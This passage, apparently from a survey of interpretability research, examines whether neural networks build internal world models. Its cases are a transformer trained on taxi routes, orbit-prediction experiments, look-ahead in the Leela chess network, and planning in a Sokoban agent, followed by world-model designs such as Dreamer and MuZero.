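Vafa and colleagues also drew the map implied by the random-walk model's routes. They asked the model for routes between 6,400 pairs of intersections and added a false street only when a turn matched no real one. The map contained flyovers across other streets and streets that left intersections in impossible directions. To check whether a few random mistakes could explain this, they drew a second map from correct routes corrupted at the same error rate. That map was much closer to the real one.

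### The map inside the random-walk model

Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined the activations of the random-walk model, which has 48 layers and 1,600 numbers in each activation. They computed a direction for each intersection by averaging the activations over many visits to it and subtracting the average over all intersections. Using these directions at layer 18, they could identify 99.6% of the intersections with at least 90% accuracy on new rides.

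To find out whether the model uses this information, the researchers "teleported" the taxi. Suppose the taxi is one block south of its destination, so it has to go north. If it were one block west of the destination, it would have to go east. At layer 11, the researchers subtracted the activation direction for the taxi's real position and added the one for the intersection to the west of the destination. If later layers use the position, the model should now choose east.

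In 200 such cases, the model made the move that fitted the new position 93% of the time, compared with 0% without the edit and 8% when the edit used random intersections. Across the whole map, the edit worked in more than half of the available cases for 94.0% of the testable intersections, and in at least one case for 99.3%.

The model also encodes where the streets lead. Beckmann and colleagues added the direction representing an intersection to a neutral activation, fed the model a move, and measured which intersection's direction grew most at the next token. The correct next intersection ranked first for 76.6% of 8,934 streets and in the top five for 93.3%. Linear probes on ordinary rides identified the next intersection 89.2% of the time, even for starting points left out of the probes' training. The model therefore has at least much of a world model in the stronger sense, which includes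 how actions change the state.

The model tracks the taxi mainly by updating recent positions, without working through the whole route again. When the researchers removed position information from earlier tokens, their accuracy in reading the current intersection from the model fell from 99.8% to 14.8% on rides of about 30 moves. Accuracy was still 99.0% when they removed information about the earlier moves instead.

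To choose among legal turns, the model needs the direction of its destination as well as a map and its position. It gets this direction from what Beckmann and colleagues call a goal compass, a two-dimensional part of the activation whose angle gives the destination's bearing. The bearings they read from it had a median error of 18.1°. When they set the angle to a chosen direction, the taxi travelled roughly that way. When they removed the compass, the model reached 23% of destinations 18 to 32 moves away, down from 94%, but more than 99% of its moves were still legal.

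Another direction in the model's activations controls how much the taxi wanders. The random walks in training rarely take the shortest route, and the model's rides to destinations 10 to 25 moves away were on average 3.72 times as long as the shortest route. Pushing activations along this direction cut that to 1.26 times. So the choice of turn depends on several representations, and the map mostly limits the options.

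### How a weak position signal produces an illegal move

Beckmann and colleagues found directions for 4,516 intersections. An activation with 1,600 numbers has room for only 1,600 directions at right angles to each other, and 90% of the variation between the intersections lies in just 244 dimensions. The directions therefore overlap, which is called superposition. On average, an intersection's direction is only 48° from the closest other intersection's direction.

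A short calculation shows why this matters. Let s be the reading along the direction for the taxi's true intersection. Let c measure how closely the direction for some wrong intersection matches it, from 1 for identical directions to 0 for directions at right angles. The reading for the wrong intersection is then

cs + n,

where n comes from everything else in the activation, which we can call noise. The wrong intersection has the stronger reading when

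n > (1 − c)s.

For a wrong intersection with c = 0.65, the noise has to exceed 178 if the position signal s is 509, the level to which the researchers restored weak signals in their repairs. If s is 360, the noise only has to exceed 126. With thousands of intersections, the noise is likely to be unusually large for at least one of them.

Once a wrong intersection has the strongest reading, later layers raise the scores of the moves that are legal at that intersection. Suppose the true intersection allows only north and east. If the wrong intersection also allows only north and east, the mistake does no immediate harm. If it allows only south, the model may drive south where there is no street.

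The harmless case is more common because intersections with the same set of legal moves tend to have similar directions. Beckmann and colleagues call this arrangement affordance packing. The directions of 91% of intersections are closer to the average of their own group than to that of any other. In the inequality above, a larger c makes a mix-up easier, so the model most easily confuses the intersections that are most likely to share legal moves. When the model recovered from a slip, the median c was 0.65 and the two intersections typically had the same legal moves. The record of recent positions can then correct the error at a later step.

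Illegal moves become likely when the signal weakens further, which happens mostly when the taxi has been driving for a long time and is still far from its destination. In training, the destination was typically 9 moves from the origin, but in the stress test behind the reconstructed map it was typically 32. States with at least 60 moves behind the taxi and at least 20 still to go made up 0.1% of states in ordinary rides and 5.4% in the stress test. They accounted for 57% of the rides that left the map.

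The model made an illegal move on 8.5% of rides in the stress test. Beckmann and colleagues sorted these moves into four main kinds. They also removed the noise from the part of the activation that encodes position and measured how much this lowered the probability of illegal moves.

| Kind of failure | Share of illegal moves | What happens | Illegal probability removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fatal slip | 25% | A wrong intersection with few of the same legal moves has the strongest reading | 80% |
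| Silent slip | 24% | The true intersection has the strongest reading, but weaker readings for others still favour an illegal move | 90% |
| Full corruption | 29% | The signal is so weak that the strongest reading belongs to an intersection with an almost unrelated direction | 63% |
| Give-up slip | 16% | Late in the ride and far from the destination, a direction that promotes stopping becomes active and the noise is high | 74% |

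In most of the remaining cases, the model gave illegal moves a total probability below 0.1%, but random sampling still selected one.

The researchers could also cause the failures. In 400 cases where the model was working normally, they added the direction of a wrong intersection. At the highest strength, this made an illegal move the model's first choice in 48% of cases, and each of those moves was legal at the wrong intersection. A random direction of the same strength made an illegal move the first choice in 12% of cases.

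The model made an illegal move on 25.6% of 10,000 rides in the detour test, where each step had a 75% chance of being a forced move. A single forced move did not weaken the position signal noticeably more than a move the model chose. But repeated detours kept the taxi far from its destination and sent it along routes that were very unlikely in training. The same four kinds of failure appeared, and almost half were full corruption.

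The compression test measured something similar. Beckmann and colleagues examined 146 pairs of routes, 94 of which failed the test. In every pair, they could read the correct shared intersection from the activations at the end of both routes. The failures arose later, during the long continuations. When they changed only the destination, the score fell from 0.98 for the nearest destinations to 0.17 for the farthest.

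### What the two studies establish

The researchers also added the direction for the taxi's true intersection at one layer after every move. The share of stress-test rides without an illegal move rose from 91.5% to 97.3%, successful detour rides from 63.1% to 71.9%, and the compression score from 0.52 to 0.69. Losing track of the taxi therefore explains about two thirds of the stress-test rides with illegal moves. It explains less of the other failures, unless editing one layer only partly corrects the tracking error. The edit also requires the taxi's true position, which the researchers had to work out for the model.

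The two studies use different standards. Vafa and colleagues define recovering a world model by behaviour, requiring the model to accept exactly the sequences that the real map allows. The random-walk model fails this standard however accurate its internal map is. This standard is also more useful to someone who wants directions.

But behaviour alone could not show why the model failed. The model may take a wrong turn because its map is missing a street, or because its map is good but it is wrong about its position. The comparison with randomly corrupted routes does not settle this, because it matched how often the model made mistakes but not what kind. A model that loses track of its position makes mistakes that follow the streets of another part of the city, so they are not random.

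Behavioural scores can also be too high. Beckmann and colleagues retrained a smaller version of the model and found that, early in training, it scored 0.40 on compression even though only 1.8% of its stress-test rides stayed on the map. This is possible because two routes can pass the compression test if the model gives both the same wrong continuations.

For the two models trained on shortest routes, the internal evidence largely supports Vafa and colleagues. Beckmann and colleagues' method reliably identified only 13% and 17% of the intersections, and teleportation worked in 27% and 32% of cases. In the model trained on plain shortest routes, a linear probe read the taxi's position with 92% accuracy, but edits along the probe's directions worked only 21% of the time. There is therefore little evidence that this model chooses turns using the representation the probe reads.

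### Testing what a model learns next

A model that has learned how a world works should find related tasks easier. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* They gave a trained model a small amount of new data and examined its inductive bias, its tendency to generalise from few examples in one way rather than another.

In the simplest case Vafa describes in MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?*, a frog jumps along a row of lily pads and calls out "left", "right" or "stay". A model learns to predict the calls. The researchers then randomly label each pad 0 or 1 and train the model further on 100 sequences of calls, each paired with the label of the final pad. They repeat this with 100 different labellings.

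If the model generalises by pad, it should give the same label to two new sequences that end on the same pad, and often different labels to sequences that end on different pads. The researchers scored each property on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. With five pads, a transformer scored 0.48 for treating the same pad alike and 0.68 for telling pads apart, although its predicted calls were always legal. In Othello, the scores were 0.70 and 0.62. A transformer with no earlier training on Othello did as well on the first measure (0.71) and better on the second (0.84).

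Vafa and colleagues argue that this test, unlike a probe, can show which description of the state a model relies on. Their results suggest that the models rely partly on legal moves. When they trained an Othello model to output the board, it often produced a wrong board with the correct legal moves. The taxi model also groups intersections by their legal moves but still distinguishes between them, so this tendency does not show that a model lacks a map.

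Their best-known example concerns planets. They trained a transformer on 10 million simulated solar systems, and its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in the planets' positions. They then trained it further to predict the gravitational force between a planet and its star. Newton's law makes this force proportional to

m₁m₂ / r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses and r is the distance between them. The model's forces were poor. When the researchers searched for a formula that fitted them, they found a different one for each of five samples of solar systems. One was cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which ignores both the distance and the mass of the star. A simple model that received the true masses, positions and velocities recovered Newton's law from the same kind of data.

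Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues reply in *The Observer Effect in World Models* (2026) that the extra training destroyed what it was supposed to measure. They repeated the experiment, but also trained a linear probe on the original model without changing the model. In new solar systems, the probe's readings correlated at 0.91 with the true force, compared with 0.45 for a probe on the raw input. After the whole model was trained further, its predictions correlated at 0.05 with the true force. The extra data contained only one star mass, and the training had weakened the model's encoding of speed and distance.

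Such narrow data can't explain all of the original result, because Vafa and colleagues used data from a single solar system only for their force arrows. They derived the strange formulas after training on thousands of systems with different star masses. Still, Internò and colleagues show that further training can make a model seem to know either less or more than it did. In a simulation of exploding stars, further training reduced the average error in predicting energy from 140% to 18%, even though the original model had predicted the explosions badly, so the model had evidently learned the answer during the extra training.

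In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) accept that the orbit model did not learn Newton's law and argue that the input format is part of the cause. Vafa and colleagues divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and gave each interval its own token. At the start of training, the tokens for neighbouring intervals are no more alike than those for distant ones. Even after training, the model's representation of these tokens gave only a blurred map of space, which made it hard to calculate distances and therefore forces.

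Liu and colleagues trained new transformers on plain coordinates and varied how much of the orbit the models could see. If Δt is a short time step and a is the planet's acceleration, then

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + a(Δt)².

A model given only the last two positions has to work out the acceleration, which depends on the force. A linear probe on such a model accounted for 99.9% of the variation in force. A model given 100 positions can fit an ellipse to them and continue along it. Probes on that model accounted for 99.8% of the variation in the shape of the ellipse but only about 90% of the variation in force. It also predicted orbits more accurately than the two-position model, so training for good predictions does not necessarily favour Newton's force-based account.

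This makes the correlation of 0.91 less impressive, since it corresponds to about 83% of the variation (0.91²). Liu and colleagues treat a somewhat better result as a sign that a model has only partially captured force. Neither group edited a network's internal representation of force to see whether the predicted orbit changed, so their results don't show whether the models use what they represent.

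### Training for a more coherent map

A standard transformer can look back at any earlier token, so its training does little to make it keep a compact summary of the sequence so far. In *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025) add a second training task to encourage such a summary. A small extra network receives the transformer's final activation at one position and the next token, and is trained to predict the transformer's final activation at the next position. Teoh and colleagues prove that if both this prediction and ordinary next-token prediction are perfect, each final activation contains everything in the history that matters for the future.

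They trained smaller models than the original on the random taxi walks, making six passes through the data, while Vafa and colleagues made one. The new method raised the compression score from 0.65 with standard training to 0.71. With random detours at 75% of steps, the share of valid rides rose from 85% to 95%. The activations were also more compact, with an effective dimension of 53 compared with 160. A simpler method that trains a model to predict several tokens at once also reached 95% on detours, but did not improve the compression score.

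When Beckmann and colleagues compared these models, probes recovered 95% of the next intersections with the new method and 82% with standard training. A wrong intersection had the strongest reading at 0.24% of stress-test steps with the new method, compared with 0.56% with standard training. The effect on behaviour was smaller, with 97.3% of stress-test rides containing no illegal moves, compared with 96.7%. Both models did better than the original random-walk model, possibly because they were trained for longer.

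The choice of training routes mattered more than the training method. All three models trained on random walks reliably encoded more than 99% of the intersections, far more than the two trained on shortest routes. Most illegal moves occurred when a ride was already long but still far from its destination. Beckmann and colleagues suggest adding such rides to the training data, but they have not tested this.

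## Do game-playing networks represent future positions, and do they act on them?

The chess models trained on game records had to infer the current board from a list of moves. The chess engine Leela Chess Zero receives the board as input, so its unobserved states are future ones, such as the position after its own move, the opponent's reply and its next move.

A conventional chess program searches future positions by trying a move on an internal board, trying the replies, and comparing the results. Leela also searches, but a neural network guides its search, and that network can play alone. When it does, it takes in one board, runs once and outputs a probability for every legal move. Nothing in the network's design generates a future position, so if it takes later moves into account, it must have learned to do so within that single run. Researchers call this ability look-ahead.

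### How Leela chooses a move without search

The network is a transformer with 15 layers, numbered 0 to 14. It treats the 64 squares of the board the way a language model treats tokens, with a separate activation for each square at every layer. Attention works in all directions, so any square can use information from any other.

After the last layer, an output stage called the policy head turns the activation at each square into two lists of numbers. One list, a, describes the square as a starting point for a move, and the other, b, describes it as a destination. The score for moving a piece from square i to square j is

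score(i → j) = aᵢ · bⱼ,

which means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the results. The policy head discards illegal moves and converts the remaining scores into probabilities. A separate output stage, the value head, estimates the chances of a win, a draw and a loss, but it plays no part in the policy head's choice.

Leela's training data came from games it played against itself using search. The search visits promising moves more often than poor ones, and the network learns to predict each move's share of the visits. For example, if a knight sacrifice receives 900 of 1,000 visits, its target is 90%. The network therefore learns to predict the result of a search through many future positions in a single run.

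In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) report that a chess network reaches a rating of over 2600 on Lichess without search. It could do this by look-ahead, or by combining many shortcuts, such as a preference for checks when the enemy king is exposed. We can't tell which from strong play alone, so they examined the network's activations.

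### Evidence that Leela looks ahead

Jenner and colleagues wanted positions in which shortcuts were likely to fail. They started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles, each with a single winning move and a record of the best line of play for both sides. They removed the puzzles that a smaller, weaker version of Leela could solve and those that the full network got wrong, which left about 22,500.

In one chess position, White moves a knight to g6 with check. Black's only reply is to capture the knight with a pawn, and White then moves a rook from d4 to h4, which is checkmate. The knight move seems only to lose a knight until one sees the rook move, which is the third move if each player's turn counts as one.

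If Leela stores information about the rook's future move at h4, then changing the activation there should make the knight move less likely. To test this, the researchers made a small change to the board that strongly affected Leela's choice but barely affected the weaker network's. They ran Leela on the altered board, and copied the activation for one square at one layer into a run on the original board. They measured the effect on the log odds of the correct move,

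ln(p / (1 − p)),

where p is its probability.

Patching the destination of the third move at layer 10 lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. Patching the most harmful other square in each puzzle, excluding the altered square and the first move's destination, lowered the log odds by only 0.55 on average, enough to reduce 50% to 37%.

The important square is the altered square in the early layers, the destination of the third move (h4 in the example) in the middle layers, and in the last layers the destination of the first move (g6), where the policy head needs the information.

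Part of the transfer from h4 to g6 takes place in a single attention head, one of 24 that work in parallel in each layer. Each head has 64 × 64 = 4,096 weights, which set how much information each square takes from every square. In head 12 of layer 12, the weight for information passing from the third destination square to the first was the head's largest in 29.8% of puzzles. When the researchers set only that weight to zero, the log odds of the correct move fell by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 18%. Setting the other 4,095 weights to zero together had a much smaller effect.

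Other heads seem to help compute the consequences of the third move. Of the network's 360 heads, 22 mostly link squares a knight's move apart, 27 link squares a bishop's move apart and 29 link squares a rook's move apart. For puzzles in which the third move was a rook move, Jenner and colleagues stopped the rook heads from carrying information out of the rook's destination, except to the square the rook came from. They did the same for knights and bishops. This lowered the log odds by at least 1.5 in 60% of the puzzles whose best line continued past the third move. Blocking the heads for other pieces, or blocking a random square, had little effect.

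The researchers also trained a probe to find the destination of the third move. For each square y, it combines the activation there, h_y, with the activation at the first move's destination, h₁:

score(y) = h_yᵀ M h₁ + c,

where training sets the matrix M and the constant c. After layer 12, the highest score was at the correct square in 92% of puzzles, compared with 15% for probes on a network with random weights. This accuracy applies to difficult puzzles that Leela solves and that have one clear best line. In quieter positions there may be no single future move to find.

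The probe shows that Leela represents a future move, and the patching and head-blocking experiments show that it uses this information. But no experiment recovered the complete board after the third move, so the evidence is more direct for future moves than for future positions.

The same results might reflect a learned pattern, such as giving up a knight on g6 when a rook can reach h4, which would also make h4 important. The pattern would have to be very general, because the same head connects the two destinations wherever they lie on the board, and the heads that matter depend on which piece makes the third move. Jenner and colleagues don't claim to know the full procedure, and they did not test whether Leela compares several lines of play, which is what they would call search.

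The puzzle selection also favoured sacrifices. In 83% of the selected puzzles, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, usually because it captures the piece there. The share in the original collection was 47%. The effects were weaker in puzzles where the reply landed on a different square.

### Longer lines and alternative lines

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, studied this dependence on puzzle type by labelling each puzzle according to which moves end on the same square. The knight sacrifice above is labelled 112 because the first two moves end on the same square and the third ends on another. A puzzle whose three moves all end on different squares is labelled 123.

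The attention head in layer 12 matters much more in type 112 puzzles than in other types. Type 111 puzzles, in which all three moves end on the same square, depend more on two heads in layer 11. Patching any single head had little effect in types 122 and 123. Leela therefore doesn't seem to have one look-ahead circuit that serves every position equally.

Cruz also looked further ahead, at the fifth and seventh moves, both made by the player. Patching the fifth move's destination affected the choice of first move in most types of five-move puzzle. The effect was largest in type 11223, where the opponent captures on the destination squares of the first and third moves, and small in type 11233. The layer 12 head was also important for these later moves, which suggests that Leela uses some of the same mechanisms to look different numbers of moves ahead.

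Probes became less accurate with each further move. Their accuracy for the seventh move was low but still better than on a random network, and Cruz concludes that this is near the limit of Leela's look-ahead. Probes could also find the opponent's moves, although patching the destination squares of those moves had no strong direct effect when the squares were separate. Jenner and colleagues suggest that the opponent's reply may be obvious in such puzzles, or that hiding a good reply from the network does not make it rate the first move lower.

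Cruz tested whether the network represents more than one line of play, using 609 puzzles with an alternative sequence of moves. Corrupting the squares relevant to one sequence often led the network to choose the other, which is evidence that it represents more than one possible future. The switch alone doesn't show that the network compares the outcomes of the two sequences. The probabilities of all moves add up to 1, so when one move becomes less likely, the next best can become the most likely without any such comparison.

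### Plans in a Sokoban agent

Leela learned from the results of a search program. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that learned only from reward. The agent plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which a worker pushes four boxes onto four targets on an 8 × 8 grid with walls. The worker can't pull boxes, so a box pushed into a corner stays there, and one careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable.

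The agent is "model-free": its designers gave it no component for predicting the effects of its actions. Its memory has three layers, each of which stores 32 numbers for every square of the grid. The agent updates this memory three times before every action, and Bush and colleagues call each update a tick.

The researchers count an agent as planning if it forms plans (sequences of possible future actions), evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and is influenced by them when it acts. To test whether the agent forms plans, they trained linear probes to predict the direction from which the worker will next step onto each square, and the direction in which the worker will next push a box off it. Each prediction is up, down, left, right or never. The correct label depends on what the agent does later, so the researchers could label a square only after the game had ended.

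Suppose the agent is going to push a box two squares right and then one square up. The correct labels trace the box's path, with "right" on its present square, "right" on the next and "up" on the one after that.

The probes did far better using the agent's memory than using the visible board. Each probe used only the 32 numbers for one square, and adding the numbers for neighbouring squares barely helped. The agent therefore stores information about a square's future mostly at that square, much as Leela stores a future move at its destination. "Never" is the right answer for most squares, so a probe could achieve high accuracy by always giving it. The researchers therefore used a score that gives equal weight to all five answers.

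When Bush and colleagues drew the probes' answers as arrows on the board, the arrows usually formed connected paths from boxes to targets, though some plans had gaps. The drawings also changed from tick to tick. In one puzzle, the agent started with a short route that turned out to be impossible, then replaced it with a longer one. In another, it changed which target a box would go to. Some paths grew forwards from a box, others backwards from a target, and several could grow at once. The researchers compare this to a bidirectional search that runs in parallel.

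The replaced route is evidence that the agent evaluates its plans, although a few examples can't show how often it does so. The plans also contain part of a world model in the stronger sense, because they include what the agent's actions will do to the boxes. But the labels cover only pushes that the agent goes on to make, so they don't show whether it could predict the results of other pushes.

The plans influence the agent's actions, so the arrows are not just a by-product of some other process that chooses those actions. The researchers tested this by changing the agent's memory to represent a different plan, and they could make the agent form and carry out that plan.

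Agents of this design also do better when they receive extra ticks before acting, as we would expect from a planner that can use the time to fill a gap in a path or replace a bad route. Bush and colleagues found that this benefit emerged during training together with the plans. The timing supports their account, but less strongly than the interventions do, because many abilities improve together as an agent learns.

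In *Path channels and plan extension kernels* (2026), Taufeeque and colleagues later described the mechanism of planning in a Sokoban network in more detail. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2026) cite both Sokoban studies as evidence that networks use the algorithms they learn. They point out that such research has concentrated on cases where the algorithm succeeds, and they re-examined Leela for cases where the algorithm finds the right move but the network plays a different one.

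### Chess solutions that disappear before the output

Sandmann and colleagues adapted the logit lens to Leela. For each layer, they removed everything that later layers would add, kept the steps that rescale the activations, and applied the policy head to all 64 squares to get a full set of move probabilities. In a tournament between these readouts, the rating rose from 993 after layer 5 to 1082 after layer 10 and 1670 after layer 13, while the complete network reached 2268.

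They then filtered the Lichess puzzles much as Jenner and colleagues did, but kept positions where the correct first move was the top choice after some middle layer and not at the output. They called these forgotten puzzles. To exclude lines that the network couldn't continue correctly, they also kept only puzzles where the network gave each of the player's later moves a probability above 50% once the earlier correct moves had been played.

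Of the puzzles that passed the basic filters, 8,648 were forgotten and 23,601 were solved by the network. These numbers don't give a failure rate for ordinary games, because both sets contain only puzzles that are difficult for a weaker network.

In one forgotten puzzle, Black can force checkmate in two turns by capturing on f1 with the queen. Every other move loses. The table shows how the probabilities of four queen moves change through the network.

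| Readout | Capture on f1 (correct) | Capture on h2 | Retreat to c8 | Retreat to d7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before layer 0 | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| After layer 0 | 45.7% | 23.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| After layer 5 | 66.5% | 23.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| After layer 11 | 60.3% | 23.3% | 0.1% | 0.6% |
| After layer 12 | 88.3% | 3.3% | 0.1% | 0.3% |
| After layer 13 | 30.6% | 3.1% | 2.4% | 7.4% |
| Output | 5.8% | 0.2% | 37.0% | 24.7% |

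The correct move is the top choice from layer 0 to layer 13, but its early lead is probably not due to look-ahead. After layer 0, the queen's four possible captures share 98% of the probability, although three of them lose. At that point the network seems to give high probability to any capture with the queen. At layer 12, the correct capture's lead over the other three widens. At layer 14, the top choice becomes retreating the queen to c8, which Stockfish rates as worse for Black by almost five pawns.

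Look-ahead still affects this output. When the researchers set the single weight in the layer 12 head to zero, the final probability of the correct move fell from 5.8% to 1.0%. The network represents the winning line and uses it, but that line doesn't determine which move the network ranks first.

Sandmann and colleagues also found look-ahead in 85.9% of the 5,597 forgotten puzzles in the patching test. They counted look-ahead as present if patching the third move's destination did more damage than 95% of patches to random squares. Probes identified the third move in these puzzles with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in solved puzzles.

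In 97.0% of forgotten puzzles, the value head gave a higher chance of winning after the correct move than after the move the network chose. In the example, it gave Black a 99.8% chance of winning after the capture on f1 and a 0.3% chance after the retreat to c8.

These estimates come from separate runs, each on a new board where the move has already been played. On the original puzzle, the value head also gives a low chance of winning. Its estimate for forgotten puzzles averages 21.6%, rising to 75.6% after the correct move, and in the example its first estimate is only 1.4%. The 97.0% figure therefore shows that the network can judge the resulting position when it receives that position as input. It doesn't show that the network makes this judgement while choosing a move, or that it knows it is playing the wrong one.

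### A learned preference for safety

In 87.3% of the forgotten solutions, the player temporarily gives up material, and 76.9% begin with a check. In 68.3% of cases, the network replaces the solution with a quiet move, one that neither captures nor gives check. Sandmann and colleagues therefore suspected that the late layers contain a learned preference for safe play, which is sensible in most games but wrong in these positions.

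To measure such preferences, they used the handwritten scores for features such as king safety and threats in an old version of Stockfish. For each legal move m, they calculated how much it changes a score c, and then averaged the changes using the probabilities π(m) from one layer:

preference = Σ π(m) × [c(after m) − c(before m)].

Suppose one move improves the safety of the player's king by 20 points and another reduces it by 40. If a layer gives these moves probabilities of 75% and 25%, its preference for king safety is the weighted average, 0.75 × 20 − 0.25 × 40 = 5. If a later layer changes the probabilities to 90% and 10%, the preference rises to 14. In 10,000 positions from computer games, preferences in the late layers shifted towards protecting the player's own king and reducing the opponent's threats, and away from attack.

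This shift could be a side effect of something else, so the researchers tried to reverse it by steering. They calculated the direction in activation space that most increases the network's preference for reducing the opponent's threats. They then pushed the activations of all 64 squares the opposite way after layer 13:

h′ = h − 0.5 × n × v,

where h is the activation, n is the average length of activations at that layer and v is the direction, scaled to length 1. They computed v from ordinary games, without using any puzzles.

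On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, this raised the share the network solved from 88.6% to about 92.4%. The network newly solved 519 puzzles but failed 129 that it had solved before. It also recovered 71.7% of the separate set of forgotten puzzles, excluding those that also appeared in the general set. Random directions had a much smaller effect.

### Other explanations

The lens might create some of the forgotten solutions, because it removes the later layers' contributions, which never happens in normal operation, and gives the correct move many chances to rank first by luck. But for 63.4% of forgotten puzzles, the solution was still present just before the network's last step, a feed-forward stage that processes each square separately. Sandmann and colleagues also found forgotten puzzles in every other Leela network they examined.

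It is less certain that look-ahead produced all these solutions. The researchers took 2,068 forgotten puzzles in which look-ahead was present and the correct move ranked first after layer 13. When they set the key weight in the layer 12 head to zero, the correct move lost first place in 29.9% of the puzzles, compared with 9.8% when they cut all the head's other weights instead. When they also cut a similar weight in layer 13, the share rose to 44.4%, compared with 7.5% in a control. These figures are minimums, because the information may also travel by other routes. In the many remaining puzzles, a middle layer may still have favoured the right move for a shallower reason, such as the preference for queen captures in the example.

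The steering result has a similar weakness. The first move of the solution is a capture, a check or a sacrifice in 98.3% of forgotten puzzles, so anything that makes the network more aggressive should help it solve more of them, even if it doesn't remove the original cause of the failure. In the general set, the same steering also solved 34.4% of the puzzles that no layer had solved. These puzzles had no earlier solution to recover, so the steering must do more than remove the cause of forgetting.

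Sandmann and colleagues tested a version of this objection. They measured how well each Stockfish score distinguishes captures, checks, sacrifices and quiet moves, and compared this with how well steering by that score works. The two were moderately correlated (0.45 for the recovery of forgotten puzzles). But steering by three of the four safety-related scores worked clearly better than this correlation predicts, especially for the opponent's threats. The fourth score, for the safety of the player's own king, was only slightly above the prediction. A bias toward certain types of move therefore doesn't explain the whole effect.

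Steering at layer 2 further supports the idea of a late override. Steering towards attack at this layer recovered 240 forgotten puzzles in the general set. In those puzzles, the correct move's probability stayed close to its usual course through the middle layers, and about three quarters of its gain in log odds came in the final layer. The steering mainly changed how the final layer processed a solution, and did little to strengthen the solution beforehand. This fits the safety explanation well, though a general bias towards attacking moves could also take effect late.

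These tests indicate that a learned preference for safety is a likely cause of many forgotten puzzles, but they don't rule out other causes. The causal tests cover only one network, and Sandmann and colleagues have not identified the circuit that produces the preference. The Stockfish scores are human descriptions of good play and may not match the features the network uses.

A fault in the training target seems unlikely. The researchers ran the search used in training on the forgotten puzzles, and it gave the correct move 93.1% of its visits on average, so the target would have rewarded the solution if these positions had appeared in training. The readout after layer 13 was also closer to this target than the final output was in 77.5% of cases.

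The last layer improves play overall, since the complete network plays far better than the readout from the layer before it. Most positions in real games don't contain a winning sacrifice, while the puzzles were chosen because they do. A preference can therefore improve play on average and still lead to the wrong move in thousands of puzzles.

In normal use, Leela's search can correct the mistake. At each position, it follows the move with the highest value of

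Q + cP√N / (1 + n),

where Q is the average result found so far for that move, P is the network's probability for it, n is the number of visits to it and N is the total number of visits to all moves. The factor c changes slowly. A move with a low P can therefore still receive a visit once N is large enough.

In the queen puzzle, the correct move has a P of 30.6% after layer 13 but only 5.8% at the output. For an unvisited move, the second term, the bonus, is cP√N. With c held fixed, N has to be about (30.6 / 5.8)² ≈ 28 times as large for the lower probability to give the same bonus. Once the search tries the capture, the value head evaluates the new position as a win.

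Sandmann and colleagues found the same pattern when they ran the full engine. With enough search, the engine solved the forgotten puzzles, but it needed more search with the final output than with the probabilities from layer 13. On puzzles the network already solved, the final output made the search more efficient.

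## Can a world model trained on what happened say what would have happened?

Leela's network and the Sokoban agent have no built-in component for predicting the effects of actions, so any look-ahead had to emerge during training. Other researchers build such a component and train it on recorded experience. The result is a world model in the stronger sense, which can calculate what would probably follow an action that nobody has taken yet. Working out what would have followed a different action on a particular past occasion is harder, because something hidden may also have affected the outcome.

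### From a camera image to an imagined future

Many designs share four components, which Oh (2026) describes in *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI*. Suppose a robot arm has to pick up a sliding cup. An encoder compresses the camera image xₜ into a much shorter list of numbers zₜ, the latent state. One image doesn't show how fast the cup is moving, so a second list, hₜ, carries information forward from earlier steps:

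hₜ = H(hₜ₋₁, zₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁),

where aₜ₋₁ is the previous action. A dynamics model then predicts zₜ from hₜ alone, without the new image. Together, H and the dynamics model form the transition function. Finally, a decoder turns latent states back into images, which helps with training and lets people inspect the states.

Because the transition function takes an action as input, the system can predict the results of actions without carrying them out. It encodes the present image and predicts the latent state that would follow an action such as "move left". It then feeds that prediction back in with another action. The resulting sequence of predicted states is called a rollout. If the system also has a component that predicts rewards, it can compare rollouts and carry out the first action of the best one. Each step after the first starts from an earlier prediction, so small errors can grow as the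 rollout gets longer.

### What the latent state has to preserve

The contents of a latent state depend on what the system has to predict from it. A racing game, for example, might show a cheering crowd beside the track.

Dreamer, a series of systems by Danijar Hafner and colleagues, learns to reconstruct each observation and to predict the reward. The reconstruction objective favors a latent state that encodes the crowd, even though the crowd has no effect on the race. Dreamer trains a policy (the part that selects actions) on imagined rollouts. During play, the policy responds to the current latent state without further rollouts, so hypothetical states affect Dreamer's decisions mostly through training.

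MuZero, which DeepMind developed for board games and Atari video games, uses a latent state that only has to support predictions of the reward, the value (the total reward to expect from here on) and the policy that its search will produce. Because the model never has to reconstruct an observation, the latent state can leave out the crowd, and two different-looking situations can share a latent state if they lead to the same rewards and choices. MuZero searches ahead before each move, much as the full Leela engine does, but it gets each new latent state from the learned transition function instead of working out each new board from the rules of chess, as Leela does.

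Joint-embedding models predict the encoding of the next observation. They can leave out details that the encoder discards, without relying on a reward to determine which details matter. Training has to prevent the encoder from turning every image into the same list of numbers, because the model could then predict perfectly without learning anything useful. Some designs prevent this by using a pretrained encoder and keeping it fixed.

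Yann LeCun, the best-known advocate of joint-embedding models, argues that reconstructing pixels wastes capacity on irrelevant visual detail. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* agrees that exact reconstruction shouldn't be the goal, but argues that it is a good way to find out what a compressed state has lost.

MuZero's narrow training target can limit what its model is able to evaluate. *What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) found that the model was poor at evaluating policies it had not encountered in training. This limits how much planning can improve on the current policy, since an improved policy would choose different actions. MuZero's search partly hides the problem because it favours actions that the current policy already makes likely, and the model is more accurate for those.

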